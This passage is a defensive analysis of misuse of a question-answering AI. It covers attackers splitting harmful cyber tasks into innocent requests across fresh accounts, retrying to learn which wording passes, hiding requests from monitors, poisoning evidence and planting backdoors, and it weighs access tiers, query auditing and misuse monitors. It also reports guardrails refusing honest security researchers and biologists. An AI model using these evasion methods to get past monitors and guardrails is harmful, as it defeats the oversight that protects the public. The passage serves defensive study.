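Retries remove this advantage. An attacker who asks again from the same account now looks like a returning customer. A stricter defender could keep refusing, but honest users retry as well, so stopping an attacker who makes R attempts means refusing some honest users R times. Let β be the share of honest requests that the defender blocks, and d the smallest share of honest users it would have to turn away completely to stop every attack. The limit becomes

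attack success ≥ 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))

In the three-piece example, d is 10/150, so with β at 1% the attacker's minimum success rises from 85% with one attempt per piece to 97% with five. Stable honest accounts lower d, but the minimum still rises with more attempts. In the favourable case from the data, it rises from 37% after two attempts to 92% after sixteen.

Part of this rise comes from how the provider counts failures. If the provider counts an honest user once, and only when every attempt has failed, the limit doesn't change with the number of retries. This formula matters less to a provider who cares more about turning honest users away than about annoying them.

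Under either way of counting, the attacker can also use retries to learn which combination of wording and account works best, by noting which requests pass. The defender learns much less from a refusal, because it doesn't reveal whether the person refused was an attacker or an honest programmer. Suppose the best combination for each of three pieces gets through 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The attacker then completes the task 2.7% of the time with one attempt per piece, and 92% of the time with ten.

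### Ninety-one tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these results on 91 artificial programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which they ran only in a sandbox. Two commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and a smaller model with its refusals removed could not complete it alone. But the smaller model could divide each task into two to six requests that a commercial service answered, and the combined answers passed the tests. The tasks needed 365 pieces in all. The researchers generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and ran the answers to confirm that each supplied the same function.

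They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives some results for an attacker who made one attempt at each piece.

| Defence | Attack success | Matched honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Filter that reads only the current request | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% |
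| Model that judges a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, with one record per linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies tested, which included having no defence, stopped many attacks while staying within both caps. The models acting as judges had only two billion parameters, so larger ones would probably recognise dangerous combinations better. But even perfect recognition didn't solve the problem. When all users shared one record, it blocked more than a fifth of the honest requests, because innocent requests from different users added up to a complete attack. Keeping separate records for each user meant it missed every attack that used a new account for each piece.

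The defences were tested on 11 families of tasks they had not seen in training. When honest requests for the same pieces were plentiful, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks through after one attempt and all of them after two. When there was only one honest request for each attacking one, the best policy held the attacker's success rate to 40% after one attempt and 84% after five. In a separate test, attackers who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while those who used a standard learning algorithm and saw only whether each request passed reached 99.4%.

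The theorems assume that new identities are available, that honest users want the same pieces, and that the service can't tell from the wording which requests are hostile. The experiments don't show how often all three assumptions hold in practice. Sun and colleagues chose how to group the honest users, since no public dataset records who shares accounts or combines answers. The harmless requests also began with the same 162-character passage, which the hostile requests lacked. Several classifiers had relied on this passage to tell the two apart, and their performance fell to about chance after the researchers removed it.

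Sun and colleagues name remedies that add information from outside the requests or limit what a user can do with the answers. The provider can link accounts more reliably, charge for new ones, limit their use, or give more access to users with an established reputation. It can also restrict a permission to a particular job, or run generated code in a sandbox instead of handing it over. A question-answering system has fewer ways to limit what users do with its answers, because the provider cannot control how someone uses a fact after reading it.

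The same difficulty affects the running harm budget that the Scientist AI guardrail might use, whether the provider keeps one budget per account or one for everybody.

### Approved users

Several AI companies now give their least restricted models only to people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for cyber security and biology and is available to any user. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, most applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cyber security and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An honest user who triggers the safeguards by accident so usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

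Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work:

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
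| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those seeking Red Team Access also need evidence of their work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. An attacker who loses such an account therefore needs time as well as money to replace it.

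OpenAI has a comparable programme. Earlier in 2026 it offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards to everyone, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards to verified defenders, and a more permissive version called GPT-5.5-Cyber to users who passed stronger checks. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and their planned defensive work, and OpenAI reviews each request before granting access.

Access tiers mainly slow users who choose the questions. Unverified users no longer get the most useful answers, and verified users have more to lose from a ban. Approved organisations also give the service stable, recognisable accounts, the condition under which Sun and colleagues found that a defence could work. If new identities are hard enough to obtain, the attacker can't keep retrying through fresh ones.

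An employee can still misuse approved access, and a thief can steal it. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers' login keys to expire within seven days, and will stop accepting such keys for this tier on December 15, 2026. At 1,000 queries a day, a stolen seven-day key allows at most 7,000 queries per account. Companies that use their access to serve clients must also limit those clients' access to the model. Under one arrangement, the client receives only finished work that the company's staff have reviewed, and never sends a prompt or sees the model's raw output. A client who wants to attack the model therefore gets very little feedback.

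A provider of Scientist AI could combine access tiers with its guardrail. If ordinary code has confirmed that a user works at a poison control centre, the scaffold can include this as an established fact in the context for the harm estimate. If the user had only typed it, the scaffold would include it as an unverified claim. The guardrail could then allow a question about a toxin from the centre and block the same question from a stranger, without the designers having to set a separate threshold for each.

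### Coarser answers, slower answers and secret weights

Providers have also reduced what each response reveals. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI, for its o-series models, and Anthropic, for Claude 4, show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting users write the beginning of the model's answer, a feature that had helped defeat the extraction defence Libon and colleagues tested.

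Coarser answers increase the number of queries an attacker needs, but often by a modest factor. The scoring system in the discussion of black-box attacks has 101 hidden numbers of ten bits each. By the limit given there, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of error needs at least 91 queries if each response carries ten bits. If the system reports only 15 possible probabilities and a refusal, each response carries at most four bits and the minimum rises to 227 queries, still below the daily allowance. Rounding is even less effective against a user who wants dangerous knowledge, since a burglar can use a 90% estimate that a house is empty as easily as a 90.13% one.

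Attackers may also be able to recover withheld details by asking for them. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If the provider of a Predictor hid the Explainer's intermediate statements, a user could guess some of them and ask for their probabilities one at a time.

Delaying each answer slows any search in which each query depends on the previous answer. For example, an attacker can narrow the location of a guardrail's boundary to about a millionth of the original range by halving the range 20 times. With a one-day delay, this takes 20 days, and using more accounts doesn't speed it up. The attacker can instead send 1,000 queries at once, spaced evenly along the range, which narrows it about a thousandfold in one day. A second round narrows it to about a millionth,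 so the search takes two days but uses 2,000 queries instead of 20. A delay therefore makes a query limit more effective, because the attacker needs more queries to finish sooner. It does little against a prepared list of questions, which the attacker can send all at once. A delay would also make the system useless in an emergency, so a provider would have to limit it to subjects where honest users can wait.

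All of these measures depend on keeping the network's weights secret. Someone with a copy can query it without limit, remove the guardrail and calculate gradients, and the provider can't take the copy back. Secrecy limits attackers to black-box access, which helps most against the small, precisely fitted changes to observations that mislead inference networks. It doesn't protect against attacks developed on a surrogate that resembles the target closely enough, or against poisoning that moves the exact posterior.

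Whether to publish the training data is a harder choice. Publishing the contextualized dataset would help an attacker build a good surrogate and show a poisoner which records to delete or copy, but withholding it would prevent outside researchers from looking for planted records. The provider could share it with approved researchers, using the same kinds of checks that now control access to models.

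### Permission to submit evidence

Query limits don't affect someone who plants evidence, so the provider needs separate rules about who may add, change or withdraw records. If each person may submit one document a day, planting 250 documents takes one person 250 days or 250 people one day. The arithmetic is the same as for queries, but a submission limit is weaker in practice because a poisoner aiming for the next training run can start months ahead and needs no responses from the system in the meantime.

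Checking submitters' identities is more useful. In the water example, a 10% chance that one hostile author was behind all the reports meant the reports together could change the odds by at most a factor of 10. If identity checks reduce that chance to 1%, the limit rises to a factor of 100. The checks make it harder for one person to submit the same lie under many names, and they let the system learn more from honest witnesses who agree. They can't detect when someone has paid real people to submit the same story.

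When gathering evidence for an answer, the scaffold could search only an approved list of sources. An attacker would then have to get a false claim onto one of those sites, which is easy if anyone can edit the site and much harder if it is an official register. The scaffold could also ignore new pages for a set period, which would give others time to notice a forgery, but an attacker who plans ahead can wait, and the system would miss the latest news.

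Restrictions on adding records don't prevent deletions. Removing seven homes from the radon survey was enough to reverse a decision, so permission to withdraw records should be protected at least as well as permission to add them. The provider could require two people to approve each withdrawal. A digital signature made inside the instrument would expose any later change to a sensor reading, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had interfered with the sensor itself.

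A closed list of submitters would also exclude people whose evidence matters. The first report of contaminated water may come from a resident with no credentials, while the water company, an approved source, has a reason to deny the contamination. With contextualization, the system can instead accept the resident's report as an unverified claim and give it little weight until separately identified people confirm it. The closed list would then apply only to records that the pipeline treats as fact, such as direct measurements.

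### Who pays for the restrictions

These restrictions first burden honest users whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its general models block most cyber work, because the skills used to find and fix a vulnerability can also be used to exploit it. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being refused after asking Claude Code about patterns in the configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer uses version-control software.

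When attacks are rare, it is hard to avoid restricting honest users by mistake. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions that triggered Fable 5's safeguards at less than 5%. If the share was 4% and one session in 10,000 was malicious, then out of a million sessions, 40,000 would trigger the safeguards and at most 100 of those would be malicious. At least 99.75% of the affected sessions would therefore belong to honest users, although some of those users would have asked for something that would be dangerous in other hands.

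Restrictions have also affected biologists. When Anthropic announced support for academic laboratories, researchers in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder some beneficial research. The program offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, but scientists at institutions without an agreement are excluded.

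Companies have disagreed about how many people to admit. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan to offer its tools widely to verified defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. A small group is easier to watch, but everyone else has to defend themselves with weaker tools. Anthropic has since expanded its programme and now accepts independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, but they can apply only for the lowest tier and need a paid plan. Established firms can produce certificates, company registrations and references more easily than a newcomer can, or a hospital in a poor country that has to secure its own network.

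Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, and it keeps data from Fable users for 30 days by default. The company plans a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A question-answering AI would receive questions about illnesses, pregnancies and legal trouble. A service that links a person's questions well enough to recognise a divided attack can also assemble a detailed picture of that person's life, and some people would stop asking questions as a result.

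Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. In one version, an independent body checks a person's identity and issues a fixed number of anonymous tokens, each good for one query. The service can then enforce a limit per person without learning who anyone is, and an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. But if the tokens can't be linked, the service can't tell which queries came from the same person, so a dangerous task that fits within one person's allowance would go unnoticed. A pseudonym that stays the same for each person would let the service examine those queries together, but the resulting history might reveal who the person is.

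## Auditing queries, evidence and refusals

A service that can tell which questions came from the same person still has to work out which combinations of answers are dangerous. Operators of statistical databases faced this problem in the 1970s. A census office, for example, wants to give out totals and averages without revealing any one person's record, but users can combine the totals to infer individual records.

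Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, gave an example with nine donors to political parties. Users may ask only for the total from donors who share an attribute, such as belonging to the steel industry or living in the Northeast. The 12 available totals cover three donors each, and together they reveal what every donor gave. A user who already knows one donation can get another with two queries. Donors in the sugar industry gave $120,000, donors in the Northeast gave $90,000, and two people belong to both groups. If the third northeastern donor gave $60,000, the third sugar donor must have given

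120,000 − 90,000 + 60,000 = 90,000 dollars

An operating system can decide whether someone may read a file without knowing what that person read before. Dobkin and colleagues point out that a database can't work this way, because the risk of an answer depends on the answers already given. They also prove that strict rules can help. Suppose every query returns the sum of exactly k records, no two queries share more than r records, and the user already knows l records. Finding another record then takes at least

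1 + (k − l − 1) / r

queries. With sums of ten records and no prior knowledge, this lower limit is two queries if they may share nine records and ten if they may share only one. The number actually needed can be higher. Two sums that share nine records, for example, reveal only the difference between the two records that they don't share. Under the one-record rule, a database with fewer than 55 records is completely safe from this attack, because it is too small for the necessary combination of queries.

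Query auditing is more flexible. The auditor compares each new query with past queries and refuses it if the combined answers would reveal a protected record. Chin and Ozsoyoglu worked on this approach in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982), and their system, Audit Expert, applied it to sums.

The auditor has to know what the user knows about the possible values. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with four hidden numbers and three answers: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the numbers can take any value, these equations have infinitely many solutions. If each number must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1, so the user learns all four numbers.

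*The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) names two main problems with restricting queries: the computation needed to track earlier ones, and collusion between users. Collusion limits the auditing of a database much as unlinkable accounts limit the auditing of a question-answering AI. The AI is harder still to audit, because an auditor can count the records that two sums share but has no such measure for two questions in ordinary language. Scientist AI would have to rely on the Predictor to recognise that two answers fit together.

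### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c, and a user has learned that the largest is 5. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 5, it doesn't reveal the exact value of any one number, so the auditor releases it. If the answer is lower, say 3, it would reveal that c is 5, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only when the answer is below 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that c is 5.

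A refusal can also reveal protected values when combined with an answer that is harmless on its own. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any of them to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and is refused, so both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

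Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, address this with simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, all of which the user already has. The user could apply the same rule and predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example with a, b and c, some possible answers would expose c, so the auditor refuses regardless of the values of a and b.

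This denies honest users some safe answers. If a, b and c come from the same distribution, c is the largest only one time in three, so the auditor withholds two safe answers for every dangerous one. But the auditor can ignore past refusals when considering the next query. An ordinary auditor would have to work out what each refusal had revealed, which is often harder than working out what an answer revealed. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a mechanism with the same aim for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other queries.

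### A guardrail that doesn't look at the answer

A question-answering AI rarely reveals a secret with certainty, so its auditor has to limit how confident a user can become about the secret. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a mechanism that sets a ceiling on this confidence. For a yes-or-no query, the mechanism calculates how confident the user would be after each answer the user considers possible. It permits the query only if that confidence would stay below the ceiling in every case.

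Suppose the burglar thinks there is a 10% chance that a house is empty, and the ceiling is 50%. Each clue triples the odds that the house is empty if it is present and divides them by three if it is absent. The first question is safe to answer because the burglar's belief would become either 25% or about 4%. If the first clue is present, a second could raise the belief to 50%, so the mechanism refuses the second question even if the second clue is absent. The burglar can predict this refusal and so learns nothing from it.

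The Scientist AI guardrail would come closer to a simulatable rule if it refused whenever any possible answer would cross the threshold, the precaution already suggested against the burglar. If probabilities had ten binary digits, the scaffold would have to estimate the harm from up to 1,023 answers to each question instead of one. Grouping the probabilities into 20 bands would reduce the work but make the guardrail somewhat less accurate near the threshold.

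Even this guardrail would not be fully simulatable, because its harm estimates come from a Predictor that uses information the user doesn't have. Suppose a user asks the same question about 20 similar compounds and gets a refusal for only one. The user learns which compound the Predictor rates as dangerous, even though the refusal didn't depend on any particular answer. A published rule that refuses questions about all 20 would not reveal which one is dangerous, but it would also block questions about the 19 harmless compounds.

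One of the design's main attractions is that the guardrail can block dangers nobody thought to list. But whenever it does, the user learns something that a list would not have revealed. Developers could use published rules for subjects where the location of the danger is itself the secret, and the ordinary guardrail elsewhere.

### Monitoring a user's history

Language model providers can't write equations for what each answer reveals, but they can use stateful monitoring, in which a classifier or another language model judges a request together with earlier ones.

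The monitor needs a log that includes refused requests as well as answered ones. For Scientist AI, a useful entry would contain the time, the account, the statement y, the context x, the answer or refusal, both harm estimates, the documents retrieved and the version of the Predictor. An attacker searching for the guardrail's boundary sends similar requests with harm estimates close to the threshold, and a log of released answers alone would show only some of them.

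The provider has to choose which requests to examine together. Grouping by account is simple and fair but misses an attacker who spreads requests across several accounts. Grouping by payment card, network address or timing can reveal connected accounts, but it may also link strangers who share a university network. Grouping by subject can bring together the pieces of one harmful task, but it also includes everyone else who works on that subject.

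Brown and colleagues tested monitoring by account with the biology questions they had built to study covert misuse. Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests. Attackers' histories contained pieces of questions that safety-trained models refuse, while honest users' histories contained pieces of biology questions that such models answer. The monitor scored each request separately, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, and passed them to a language model that judged the user as a whole.

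This raised the detection score from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small filter trained on the same attacks, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. Guessing would score 0.50.

Attackers can hide dangerous requests among harmless ones. A monitor that read only a user's latest requests failed against this tactic, because the harmless requests pushed the dangerous ones out of the set it read. Keeping the most suspicious requests in that set prevents this, but the added harmless requests still caused many more false alarms in every monitor that Brown and colleagues tried.

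Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also asked whether a monitor raises its alarm at the right time. They generated about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent uses tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns text containing a hidden malicious instruction. For each harmful conversation, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor's first alarm counts as timely only if it falls inside this window.

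The table gives results for four of the 17 kinds of monitor tested. All four ran on Google's Gemma 4 26B and were allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | Split tasks caught | Split tasks, timely alarm | Injections caught | Injections, timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the conversation and judges what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |
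| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the tasks was the best at catching split tasks but did no better than chance on injections, where its false-alarm rate never fell below 63%. Judging the agent's actions worked on both kinds of attack. A provider who tested monitors only against split tasks would therefore have chosen one that fails against injections.

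Nearly all the badly timed alarms on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The best figure, 49.5%, is also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold using the same conversations they scored it on. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered the timing scores on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average.

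Pramod and colleagues also changed copies of harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. Interrupting the conversation achieves nothing, since nothing harmful happened in it, but a provider looking for people who repeatedly test the guardrail may want a record of the attempt.

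One model wrote all the conversations and simulated all the tools, and nobody in the main tests tried to evade the monitors, so real attackers would probably do better. The result about actions also needs adapting for a Predictor, whose only action is to release an answer; it doesn't send emails or run programs. A monitor for Scientist AI should judge the combined content of the released answers rather than how alarming the questions sound. It would have to act before the last answer an attacker needs is released, because a provider can sometimes cancel an agent's task but can't take back information a user has already read.

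### When attackers are rare

Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts are malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alert multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which raises them from about 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 111.

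This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world and avoid measures that depend on its frequency, but their 10% limit on false alarms would allow a million false alerts on this service. Even if the monitor caught 95 of the 100 attackers, only about one alert in 10,500 would be correct.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless the provider states the period it covers. If the monitor checks each account every day, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag nearly 300,000 honest users at least once in a month. In practice, the same people would tend to set it off repeatedly, so it would flag fewer users, but the false alarms would fall more heavily on toxicologists, security researchers and novelists.

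If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each of the 10,090 alerts, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, or more than a year for one person. A second automatic check can reduce this. If it catches 90% of the attackers who reach it and clears 99% of the honest users, about 81 attackers and 100 honest users remain for people to review carefully. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if two language models read the same messages. The second check should therefore use other information, such as payment records or proof of the person's profession.

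How a service responds to an alert matters as much as how often alerts are right. In Brown and colleagues' design, the service denies all further requests from a flagged user. In this example, that would cut off about 10,000 honest people to stop 90 attackers. The service could instead respond to the first alert by asking for identification or applying a stricter guardrail, and ban the user only after a person has reviewed the case. For a harm as serious as a biological attack, a provider might reasonably pause an account after the first alert if a reviewer looks at the case within hours.

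### Records of where evidence came from

Monitoring users doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the evidence. To check for tampering, an auditor can start with provenance, the record of where the evidence came from and who handled it. If a health ministry's report reached the database through an unknown website, the auditor can fetch the original and compare the two. When somebody discovers a forgery, the auditor can also use provenance to find everything else that came from the same person. But provenance checks won't catch a lie that its author submitted openly, because the record of where it came from is accurate.

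Digital signatures make part of this record hard to forge. The source signs a record with a secret key, and anyone can check that the record hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show that the record was true when the source signed it, and anyone who steals the key can sign forgeries.

Signatures also don't show that a record is missing. In the earlier example, a competitor removed three successes from a hospital's results for 20 patients. Each of the remaining 17 records could still carry a valid signature. If the hospital had numbered the patients when treatment began and signed each number together with the result, the auditor would notice three missing numbers. An attacker could still remove the last three records without leaving a gap, so the hospital would also have to publish the running total.

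Numbering records can reveal that one is missing only if it was numbered in the first place. A company that runs a trial without registering it, or a clinic that never writes down a bad result, leaves no gap in the numbers. To detect these omissions, the auditor needs evidence from outside the file, such as a register of planned trials, pharmacy deliveries or payments to patients.

Quotas limit how much evidence one source can supply. A quota on each source's share of the whole training set would not stop a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. A quota for each subject would work better. If no source may supply more than five documents on a subject, an attacker needs 50 apparently separate sources to plant 250 documents on it. Quotas work badly for obscure subjects, where the only honest source may be one company's website or one local newspaper.

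### How few records would reverse a conclusion

An auditor can also use the poisoning calculation to test how fragile a decision is. Naveiro and colleagues note this use of their method for attacking Bayesian decisions, and link it to work by Broderick and colleagues on the fewest observations one must remove to change a conclusion. The auditor looks for the smallest set of deletions that would reverse the decision. For the hospital's original file, that set is three successes out of 20 records.

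Trying every combination is impossible for a large dataset, so the auditor estimates the influence of each record from samples of the posterior. Let h be the quantity that the decision depends on. Giving slightly more weight to record i in the weighted posterior changes the average of h at the rate

Cov( h , log p(X_i | θ) )

Here Cov is the covariance across posterior samples. It is positive when the parameter values that make h large also make record i more probable.

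In the hospital's file, h is the success rate, and for each success the covariance is 8/22² ≈ 0.0165. Deleting one success should therefore lower the expected success rate by about 0.0165. The exact fall, from 14/22 to 13/21, is 0.0173. The original estimate was 0.036 above the hospital's threshold of 0.6, so the approximation correctly predicts that it takes three deletions, not two, to bring the estimate below the threshold.

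The approximation gets worse as deletions accumulate. An auditor who ranks the records only once, the quick method that failed on the Meuse soil data, could call a fragile conclusion robust. Recalculating after every deletion is safer, but it still can't prove robustness in a large dataset. If the search finds seven deletions that reverse a decision, a better search might find five.

Every close decision is fragile, so a fragile conclusion isn't evidence of tampering. The test is useful mainly because it shows which records to check. The decision about radon in Lake County depended on seven of 919 homes, and an inspector could measure those seven again in a few days.

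Copied records can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. In the water example, a reasoner who counts ten reports from one source as ten separate witnesses becomes almost certain that the water is contaminated. An auditor would have to delete seven of the ten reports to bring the probability below 50%, so the conclusion passes a test that removes one record at a time. If the auditor removes the whole source, the probability falls back to 0.1%. The test should therefore remove single records, entire sources, and groups of sources that may have the same owner.

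The test is harder to apply to records that never arrived, because the auditor cannot delete them. The auditor can add hypothetical records instead. After the competitor's attack, the hospital has ten successes and seven failures, which give an estimate of 0.579, and it rejects the treatment. One more success would raise the estimate to exactly 0.6 and reverse the decision.

If a register shows that 20 patients began treatment, the three missing results could put the estimate anywhere from 0.5 (all failures) to 0.636 (all successes). The hospital can't safely decide until it finds those results. Without the register, the auditor would know that one missing success would matter, but not whether any were missing.

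For Scientist AI, the scaffold could run this test on the evidence it retrieves for a question. With ten sources, it would leave out one at a time and query the Predictor ten more times. Testing training data this way would require a new training run for each source, so developers could test only a few large groups of sources or rely on approximations. They would also have to know which conclusions to test. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would pass every test in which the phrase doesn't appear.

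### Auditing before release or afterwards

Shmatikov distinguishes online auditing, which checks each query before the database answers it, from offline auditing, which examines a collection of queries and answers later. Online auditing can prevent a leak, but it has to decide quickly, and a refusal may itself reveal something. Offline auditing doesn't refuse queries, so it avoids that risk, and it can use everything the user did afterwards, but it finds a breach only after the user has the answer.

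Online auditing also depends on the order of queries, because each answer limits what the auditor can safely release next. A user who asks trivial questions early can block more valuable ones later. A provider can avoid this by deciding in advance which queries it will answer. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* finds that Audit Expert needs much less storage and time in this static mode, which makes it practical for large databases. A general question-answering system can't list its questions in advance, though a specialised one for a hospital or a regulator might be able to.

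Later audits are still worthwhile for Scientist AI. They can identify accounts to ban, reveal that a threshold is too loose, and show whether several permitted answers combined into something dangerous. Reviewers can also estimate how often the monitor misses attacks by reading a random sample of requests that raised no alarm. But if only 100 of a service's 10 million users are attackers, the sample would have to be very large to include one, so a provider would learn more by hiring people to run test attacks and counting how many the monitor catches.

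The work needed to correct a forgery found late depends on where the forged evidence went. If the system retrieved a forged page, the provider can remove it and recalculate the affected answers, as long as the log shows which answers used it. If the forgery was in the training data, the provider may have to retrain the Predictor. The provider should therefore apply the stricter checks before training.

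### Internal and independent auditors

A provider's own auditors can read the logs, training data and network's weights, but they work for a company that loses money when it bans customers, delays a release or admits that somebody poisoned its data. Independent auditors have less reason to overlook a problem but usually see less of the system.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that seeing only inputs and outputs isn't enough. An auditor with such access is in the same position as a black-box attacker, but has to find every serious fault, while the attacker needs only one. If a backdoor responds to one phrase in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 different phrases has a 1% chance of finding it. Someone who can search the training data might notice the same odd phrase in 250 documents.

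Providers are reluctant to hand over private logs and training data. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post, proposes having an open-weight language model carry out the audit inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The provider and the outside party both sign the audit plan, and neither can read the other's raw inputs or change the plan alone. The design relies on the hardware and on the model classifying ordinary material correctly, but it doesn't require either party to be honest.

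Both parties can also test an identical copy of the auditing model offline as often as they like. This lets them check its quality, but a dishonest provider could use the copy to prepare records that the model will misjudge. The auditor could reduce this risk by having a person read a random sample of the records.

An independent audit of the logs also requires that the provider can't edit them beforehand. The provider could send the auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would let the auditor later detect any change without having stored the log. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal requests that the provider never logged, so the auditor could also send a few test requests from ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the log.

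### Keeping the history private

A monitor can combine only the requests it still has. Suppose a service deletes its logs after 30 days, and an attacker needs answers to 12 innocent-looking questions. By asking one every 31 days, the attacker finishes in about 11 months, and the logs never contain two of the questions at once. Keeping logs for a year would catch this attacker but not a more patient one, and it would expose a year of everyone's questions to theft, court orders and snooping by employees.

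Brown and colleagues' monitor needs less data because it keeps at most 30 requests per user. But it keeps the most suspicious ones, which for an honest person may be the questions about drugs, poisons or suicide that they would least like others to read. A service with 10 million users would hold up to 300 million of these requests. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and warn that false alarms can send innocent conversations to human reviewers. A provider could hide a user's identity from reviewers until they confirm a serious concern, and delete the material when an alert turns out to be false.

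A shared query history also leaks information from one user to another. Suppose the guardrail refuses to give the second half of a dangerous answer if anyone has already asked for the first half. A chemist who is refused the second half learns that somebody else is working on the same problem and, if the chemist has only one competitor, who it is.

Dwork, Naor and Vadhan, in *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, study how to keep people who query a database from learning about one another's queries. They use differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data would barely change the probabilities of the results, and apply it to each analyst's queries as well as to the records. A guardrail with this guarantee would hide the competitor's work from the chemist. It would also have to treat a request for the second half of the answer almost as if nobody had asked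 for the first, so an attacker with two accounts could collect both halves.
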